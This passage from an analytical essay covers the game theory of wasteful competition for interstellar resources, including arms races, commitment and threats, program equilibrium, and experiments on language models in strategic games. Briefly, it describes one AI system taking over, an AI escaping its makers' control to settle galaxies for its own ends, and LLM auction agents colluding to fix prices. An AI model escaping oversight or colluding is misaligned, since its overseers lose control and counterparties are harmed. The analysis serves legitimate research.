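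3. When both sides have arms of e, another unit is worth 0.8/(4e). Setting this equal to its cost of 1 gives e = 0.2.
4. After paying for its arms, each side has an expected 0.2 if they fight and 0.3 if they settle.

Settling saves the rivals the 20 percent of the prize that war would have destroyed, but they have already spent the equivalent of 40 percent of the prize on arms. Only an agreement made before arming could have avoided that spending and left each side with half the prize.

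Neither side would gain by disarming alone. If one side had no arms and the other had 0.2, the armed side would certainly win a war and could get 0.8 by fighting. The unarmed side would get only its half of the saving from avoiding war, 0.1, instead of the 0.3 it nets by arming.

The way rivals divide the prize also affects how much they arm. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) shows that different division rules have real economic effects. In the example, if the rivals divided the prize in proportion to their arms, each would spend 0.25 on arms and net 0.25.

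| Share of the prize that war would destroy | Total arms if rivals share the saving equally | Total arms if shares follow arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% of V | 50% of V |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

If rivals settle peacefully and share equally what they save by avoiding war, they put fewer resources into arms when war would be more destructive, because arms are worth less if little would be left to win. The prospect of a more destructive war does not reduce arming if they instead divide the resources according to their arms. Equal rivals would both prefer to share the savings equally, but when they arm, they have to be confident that later bargaining will follow that rule.

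These costs could also recur. Suppose both sides must spend 0.2 on arms each period to keep an even share of a prize worth 1 per period. Each nets 0.3 per period while peace lasts. If a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of the prize but leave the winner with no one to arm against, each side would expect 0.4 in every later period. Patient rivals would then choose war. Powell identifies this as a separate cause of war, and quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to start a war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also note that longer time horizons can lead to conflict instead of settlement. Whether settlers would face this choice depends partly on the resources needed to defend a star.

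### Keeping an agreement across space

An agreement to stay unarmed would save the most, but the rivals would have no arms to enforce it. In the example, if one side secretly built even a very small force, it would be certain to win a war against its unarmed rival, so it could demand 0.9 of the prize in a settlement instead of 0.5. Both sides would therefore want to inspect each other.

Inspection is most practical before anyone launches, while the rivals still share a solar system. Inspectors would have to look for the launchers and probes themselves, because a launch's energy use would be easy to hide in an economy that used much of the Sun's output. Accelerating a 9-kilogram probe to a gamma of 3.7 takes about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 13 seconds. Missing even one probe could defeat the agreement, because a single probe that copies itself might claim a whole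 galaxy.

If inspectors detected a forbidden launch, the other side could respond by sending a faster probe. If the forbidden probe travels at a gamma of 3.7 and the reply at 7.4, the reply must leave within about six weeks to arrive first at a star 4 light-years away, but it can leave up to 2,900 years later for a target 100,000 light-years away. Neighbours can therefore enforce an agreement about distant targets more easily than one about nearby stars. However, no reply can overtake a forbidden probe that already travels at the highest speed a probe can survive.

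Once the rivals have spread out, they can no longer police each other in this way. Sandberg warns that the waste could be major if settlers have no ground rules, or bad ones, when they lose contact.

The rivals might instead build their agreement into the probes. Each probe would carry a map of the regions it may claim, and both sides would inspect the probe before launch. Nobody would then have to enforce the boundary from home, as long as the probe and its copies followed their instructions. But the owner could swap the probe after the inspection or send it new orders by radio. A probe could be built to ignore new orders, but then nobody could correct its mistakes or tell it how to respond to aliens. Inspectors would also have to predict how the probe's AI system would behave in places nobody had seen.

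How long such an agreement has to last depends on how easily settlers can defend their claims. If nobody can take a settled star, the agreement matters only until every star is settled. If attackers can take settled stars, the boundaries have to hold for as long as the stars are worth having.

### Threatening to burn one's own stars

Sandberg assumes that claims are secure because a holder could destroy its resources before an invader took them. If an invader believed this threat, and the rivals shared the saving equally, they would have little reason to arm, as in the last row of the table. But the threat has two weaknesses.

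A holder that threatens to burn its resources if invaded may prefer to surrender once an invader arrives. If the invader offers to leave it a tenth of its resources, a holder that cares only about resources does better by accepting than by burning everything. An invader that expects this has a good reason to invade. The holder therefore needs a way to commit itself in advance, such as machinery that destroys everything automatically, and it has to convince distant powers that the machinery exists.

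The holder may also have too little time to burn its star. An invader travelling at a gamma of 3.7 arrives soon after the light from its launch. If the burn took 1,000 years, which would already require an enormous output of energy, the holder could finish only if the invader had set out from more than about 26,000 light-years away. Destroying only the factories would be much quicker, but it would not deter many invaders, because by Sandberg's estimate they could be using the system in 40 years anyway. The threat is more convincing for fuel that the holder has already collected than for the star itself.

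Settlers might not need to threaten their own stars if defence is easier than attack in other ways. A defender can use the resources of a whole system, while an attacker has to bring its forces across interstellar space. But fast projectiles are extremely destructive and arrive with little warning. One tonne of matter at a gamma of 3.7 carries about as much energy as 58,000 megatons of TNT. Such weapons are better for destroying a system than for capturing it, so they would appeal more to a power that feared its neighbour than to one that wanted its neighbour's resources.

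Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk puts the probability at about 80 percent and infers that unrestrained competition with locust-like rivals might lose about 20 percent of the future's value. The 20 percent figure is based on no loss if defence has the advantage and a total loss if it does not. But rivals could waste resources in the race even if every claim were secure, and some of the prize would probably survive even if attack were easier. The 80 percent is also a guess, because nobody has tested weapons or defences at anything like these speeds.

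### Rivals who want the burning

Every bargain discussed so far depends on both sides wanting to avoid waste. Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse races that everyone would rather slow down with competition against locusts. He is optimistic that better technology will help rivals coordinate to end an ordinary arms race, but locusts may gain an advantage from burning resources and do not want to stop.

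The bargaining model shows when no deal with locusts is possible. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of a prize worth 1, and each side has an even chance of winning. Ordinary rivals expect 0.4 each from war, so a settlement saves 0.2 for them to share. But if one side is made up of locusts that count everything burned as a gain, whoever burns it, war is worth 0.6 to that side, its expected 0.4 plus the 0.2 destroyed. The other side still expects 0.4. The two values add up to the whole prize, so no peaceful split can make both sides better off than war.

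This requires an extreme set of values. Locusts who counted only what they themselves consumed would lose something in a war, and might accept a smaller territory to avoid one. Carlsmith admits that he chose the locusts as a hard case. He also lists milder advantages. An actor has more strategies available if it is willing to lie or cause suffering, acts without much reflection, or does not mind if its descendants end up with different values.

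If such advantages turn out to matter, Carlsmith thinks good outcomes may require somebody to stop the most competitive values from arising or gaining much power. He finds this frightening too, because anyone with enough control to prevent the competition could also become a tyrant or end progress.

### Threats that only one side can afford

Even without locusts, rivals with the same resources may not get equally good bargains. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world where people control 99 percent of resources and an AI system with different goals controls 1 percent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI system. If every group could copy whatever the AI system did to gain influence, people should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the future. Christiano regards this as a useful approximation and lists eleven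 ways it could fail.

One possible threat is to destroy everything. Suppose that 99 percent of the world's agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If it carried out the threat, it would lose only the 1 percent it already has, whereas the majority would lose 99 percent by carrying out a similar threat. If the majority cares only about its share, it does better by giving in when it thinks the chance of destruction if it refuses is above 49.5 percent.

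Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is. He points out that a majority can sometimes stop a minority instead of copying it. That might be difficult for galactic powers if the minority was already far away.

Dai invented a game to show that strategy-stealing can fail even when both sides have the same means of causing harm. Two players, A and B, compete for a victory only one can have. A cares somewhat about what happens if it loses, and B does not.

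| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first. It can press a button, with a 60 percent chance that it wins and a 40 percent chance that both players lose. It can also surrender, which makes B the winner, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, except that pressing the button gives B the 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

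The solution starts with B's decision. B expects 1.8 from pressing, 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so it will press if it gets the button. A therefore expects 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. It surrenders, and B wins without either player pressing the button.

A surrenders because a victory for B is worth 2 to it, more than the 1.8 it expects from pressing. If A cared as little about B's victory as B does about A's, it would press. A could try to copy B by threatening to press unless B agreed to a fair coin toss. But B knows that A would rather surrender than carry out the threat, so it has no reason to agree.

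The peaceful ending also depends on the order of moves. If B had the button first, B would press it at once, because B would expect A to pass. The chance that both players lose would then be 40 percent, and A would have no opportunity to prevent it by surrendering.

In the discussion of Dai's game, Greenblatt argued that negotiation over space should be fairly easy, because he did not expect many negotiators to have strongly locust-like values. Dai replied that easy negotiation does not make strategy-stealing work, because some parties can credibly threaten to burn the world, or to risk burning it, and others cannot copy them. Such a threat can change who gets what even if it is never carried out.

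A would do better if the players could bind themselves to a lottery instead. B would accept any lottery that gave it more than a 60 percent chance of winning, since pressing the button gives it at most that. If B's chance were just above 60 percent, A's expected payoff would be almost 2.4, compared with 2 from surrendering. Every such lottery avoids the risk that both players lose, as does A's surrender, so the outcome is equally efficient whether A has almost a 40 percent chance of winning or none.

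## How AI could change the contestants

Advanced AI could make rivals more or less equal and increase or reduce their number. It could also affect how well they calculate and whether they keep agreements. Most of these changes could raise or lower the share of a prize that rivals waste.

### Leads and imitation

The value of a head start depends on how fast the rivals grow. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the one that is four months ahead is only 1 percent larger. If both double every month, a four-month lead makes it 16 times as large. If each side's cost of effort is inversely proportional to the size of its economy, the formulas for unequal rivals imply that an all-pay auction wastes 99 percent of the prize when the leader is 1 percent larger, and about 6 percent when it is 16 times as large. In a lottery contest, the waste falls from 50 to 11 percent.

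Imitation can narrow the gap between rivals. A follower that steals the leader's designs or hires its engineers may stay only a few weeks behind. But the leader's advantage depends on how many times it doubles during the lag. If growth speeds up from one doubling a month to two and the lag stays at four months, the advantage grows from 16-fold to 256-fold. Imitation keeps rivals evenly matched only if it speeds up as much as growth does.

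People in laboratory contests tend to try less hard as one player pulls ahead, but this may depend on the size of the lead. In the two-stage contests of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), later bids fell as a head start grew, but apparently not while it was small. Players who had already spent more also tended to bid more.

Some argue that the first contestant to build solar collectors in orbit around the Sun could gain a decisive lead. Collectors could power the factories that build more collectors, so construction would keep accelerating. In one plan, gathering the material takes 31 years, and 99 percent of the mining happens in the last four. Proponents estimate that after four years of this growth, the first builder would have about 80 times as many collectors as it began with. If it began with $500 million, a rival would then need $40 billion to catch up. The first builder could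 use its extra energy to defeat its rivals.

Critics doubt that anyone would get such a head start. A power would lose so much by waiting a year that none with the technology would choose to wait, and powers that all start at once would be evenly matched, which is when rivals waste the most. Growth on Earth might also settle the contest before anyone builds much in space. One critic thinks developing the missing technology would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. Even a proponent is only about 20 percent confident that a builder could disguise the work as asteroid mining.

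A latecomer could also place its collectors closer to the Sun, shading the first builder's. Both sides might then keep moving inward until their collectors overheated, and the shaded hardware would be wasted.

A leader might instead use its lead to attack. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, predicts that one AI system will end up in control if it can prepare an attack in less time than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. The follower is almost always ready if an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, but almost never if an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60. In this model, faster imitation makes a takeover less likely, but it also leaves more powers to compete for the stars.

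Models from leading AI developers have scored close to each other on some tests. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the first and tenth models in a public ranking had narrowed from 11.9 to 5.4 percent in about a year. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. The models' competitiveness scores fell between 0.28 and 0.38, with no systematic difference between developers.

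These tests do not measure the gaps between future claimants to the stars, because they leave out factories, launchers and energy, and the claimants may be governments or organisations that do not exist yet. A lag that makes little difference to today's test scores could also give the leader a 16-fold advantage if growth became fast enough.

### Copies and entrants

Copying an AI system is much cheaper than raising and training a person, so AI could bring many more contestants into a competition. With free entry, equal rivals keep joining until they have used up the prize. But the number of rivals depends on the copies' goals. A lottery contest among 100 copies wastes 99 percent of the prize if each copy competes for itself, but 50 percent if each works loyally for one of two owners, because the contest then has only two players.

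Copies of the same AI model don't necessarily share a goal. Affonso's games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Most of the models Affonso paired with copies of themselves cooperated with the copies about as much as with other models, or more. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round. The instructions gave each copy its own payoffs and called its opponent "another player", so the copies had no particular reason to think they were on the same side.

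An owner might also use copies to pose as many separate contestants. Under Tullock's formula with r = 0.5, spreading the same effort over 100 copies makes it count ten times as much. If both sides do this, the advantage cancels out and they have wasted the resources they used on the copies. The trick could work where officials treat every applicant separately, as with the import wholesalers that Krueger studied. It would not help in a lottery between identical probes, where r is 1.

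Copies of one power's AI might become several rivals over millions of years. Error correction can preserve the text of their instructions, but copies in distant galaxies could still interpret that text differently and would have no quick way to settle the disagreement. The number of rivals could also fall if they jointly built a successor whose goals were a compromise between theirs and gave it their resources.

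### Agreements between programs

Rivals run by computer programs could, in principle, read each other's programs before they act. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. He proved that such programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did.

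Applied to a lottery contest for a prize worth 1, the method works as follows.

1. Both powers submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, spend nothing and take half the prize. Otherwise, spend 0.25."
2. The programs match, so each power gets 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary contest.
3. A power that submits a different program faces an effort of 0.25. Its best reply is to spend 0.25 too, which leaves it with only 0.25.

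Neither side gains by switching programs, and the waste falls from 50 percent to zero without any outside authority. But two programs written for the same purpose fail to match if they differ by a single character. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a more flexible program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate outright. Each simulation above that one then copies its choice, so both programs cooperate.

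These results are difficult to apply to real AI systems. A modern AI system consists largely of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet work out from those numbers what the system would do in every situation. Even if each rival understood the other's program perfectly, it would also need to know that this program controlled all of the other's machines, including any hidden ones.

AI might make inspection easier too. Two powers could jointly build an AI inspector, let it examine everything, have it report only whether each side was keeping the agreement, and then erase it. Each could then prove what forces it had without revealing where they were. But both would have to trust the inspector, and it could not report on places it had never been shown.

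Tennenholtz's theorem also allows very unequal agreements. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and A's program demands 90 percent of it and spends 1 on the contest if B refuses. If B reads this program before choosing its own, it does best by accepting the remaining 10 percent. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit to such demands without reading the other's program, each spends 1 and wins half the prize, so each loses 0.5 and together they waste twice the prize's value.

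In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo worries that agents will rush into commitments before they have thought carefully about the consequences. Faster thinking could help them notice this danger, but it could also make them hurry to commit before their rivals do.

### How language models play contests

There is almost no direct evidence on how much AI systems would spend in a contest. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games and found none that used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. Affonso's 38 games include an all-pay auction, but the paper combines the auction's results with those of three other competitive games and reports no separate spending figure. An undated dashboard, *Model Performance Leaderboard*, lists average all-pay bids between 26 and 34 for three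 small models. It omits the size of the prize and the number of bidders, so one cannot compare these bids with the equilibrium.

Language models have done fairly well in ordinary auctions, where only the winner pays. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) describes more than 1,000 such auctions with five models. The model designed for step-by-step reasoning bid close to the equilibrium when each bidder had its own private value for the prize.

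People did better than language models in a contest with fixed budgets. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, each won by whoever made more trips to it. People submitted about 200 valid strategies, and they took all of the top ten places in the first tournament that included the models. They had submitted their strategies by November 2025, so newer models might do better. The experiment tested how well contestants allocate effort, but it could not show whether they spend too much, because unspent trips had no value.

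Teo proposes that language models play familiar games by retrieving textbook solutions and so avoid people's systematic errors. If that were true of contests, nine AI players would spend about 89 percent of a prize, far below the 293 percent that nine people spent in the laboratory. But Teo's own survey includes a strong counterexample from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is never to cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people.

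Telling people that they face a machine can change how hard they compete. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of an auction much like Shubik's dollar auction, for a prize of 100 points. Some played against other people and some against bidding programs trained on human play (not language models). The experimenters also varied what they told players about their opponents, without saying anything false.

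- Players who read that their opponent was or might be human pushed the typical closing price up by 6.7 points.
- Players who read that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points.
- A real machine opponent, whatever the description, lowered the price by about 9 points.

The closing price is only the higher of the two bids, so these figures do not show total spending. Lower prices also did not mean that players reached a truce. Both sides made a profit in 14.9 percent of human pairs, some of whom took turns winning at low prices, but in only 5.1 percent of pairs with a machine. The programs had learned from 206 human pairs, only 28 of which ended this way. A power run by people might therefore compete less hard against a rival it believes is controlled by an optimising machine, so every power would have a reason to claim to have one.

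AI systems' willingness to bargain seems to depend heavily on who trained them. In Affonso's cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed between versions, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over several releases of OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models. A power that relied on its rival's AI system to cooperate would have to worry that the next update could make it less cooperative.

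Some models also stopped cooperating once their opponent could no longer punish them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, which was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, though Affonso tested the largest models only once in each combination of game and opponent. Settlers would be in a similar position once they moved too far apart to punish each other.

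Models can waste part of a prize by asking for too little. In one of Affonso's games, two players each name a share of 100 tokens and receive it if the two demands add up to no more than 100. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent. If two of them played each other and made such demands, 18 to 36 percent of the tokens would go unclaimed. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studies a game in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Some models made very generous offers, apparently to avoid rejection.

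Several models also colluded when they could communicate. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, another language model classified the agents' conduct as clearly anti-competitive in 19 to 75 percent of games, depending on which model the agents used. Collusion harms the seller in an ordinary auction, but unclaimed stars have no seller, so rivals who agreed not to bid against each other would avoid waste without cheating anyone.

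### Safety as a bid

Rivals can also compete by taking risks. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that try to build the first powerful AI system and can get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions.

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race.
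- The winner's s is the chance that its system is safe. If it is not, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.
- After a safe win, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1, which is full safety. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(1 + e(n − 1)), with the same cap. If all capabilities are public and e is 1, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead over the second team, or the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety. The table gives the risk of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 4.

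| What the teams know | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race closer, so each team has more to gain from cutting safety. Information about rivals' positions is dangerous in this example because teams that discover they are nearly level keep cutting safety to get ahead, until almost none is left.

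More teams can sometimes reduce the risk. When enmity is low (e = 0.1), μ is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39 to 37.5 percent, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the better of two and can take more safety precautions.

Later models change some of these results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous if the rivals turn out to be close and safer if they turn out to be far apart, so openness can reduce the risk overall. In *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), teams race over many rounds and copy whichever approach is succeeding. Whether careful teams survive depends on how soon a team can win and how large the risks are.

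*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing teams that divide their spending between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to one team can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the others can no longer keep up. But subsidising a team that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals can make a disaster more likely.

Limited budgets do not protect a prize from the losses caused by cutting safety, just as they do not protect crowded orbits from debris. Settlers who cut safety might launch self-copying probes before anyone has checked what the probes will do after landing.

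An AI system that escaped its makers' control could settle every reachable galaxy and use the resources for its own ends. Its makers would lose the whole prize, even if the contest burned no stars. The dissipation rate would not include this loss because it counts only resources spent on competing.

### Present spending on AI

Today's competition between AI companies only partly resembles an all-pay auction. Each company spends heavily and cannot get its money back if another pulls ahead. But several AI companies have paying customers at the same time, whereas only the highest bidder wins anything in an all-pay auction. Much of their spending also pays for data centres and power supplies that stay useful whichever company leads.

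Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies spend $100 billion each. Each spends $70 billion on data centres that pay for themselves by serving customers, $10 billion on the higher salaries and chip prices caused by competition for scarce engineers and equipment, and $20 billion on duplicating research that the other has already done. The higher salaries and prices are mostly transfers, so the waste is about $20 billion per company rather than $100 billion. The true proportions are hard to measure because the same computers can serve customers one day and train a rival model the next.

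Some productive investment may still be part of a contest. A data centre that covers its costs today could also help its owner automate AI research first, so a company might build it earlier or larger than it otherwise would. Only the extra cost of building it too early or too large would count as waste.

Total spending can also understate the harm from competition. A company that skips safety tests to release a model sooner spends less but increases the risk to everyone else.
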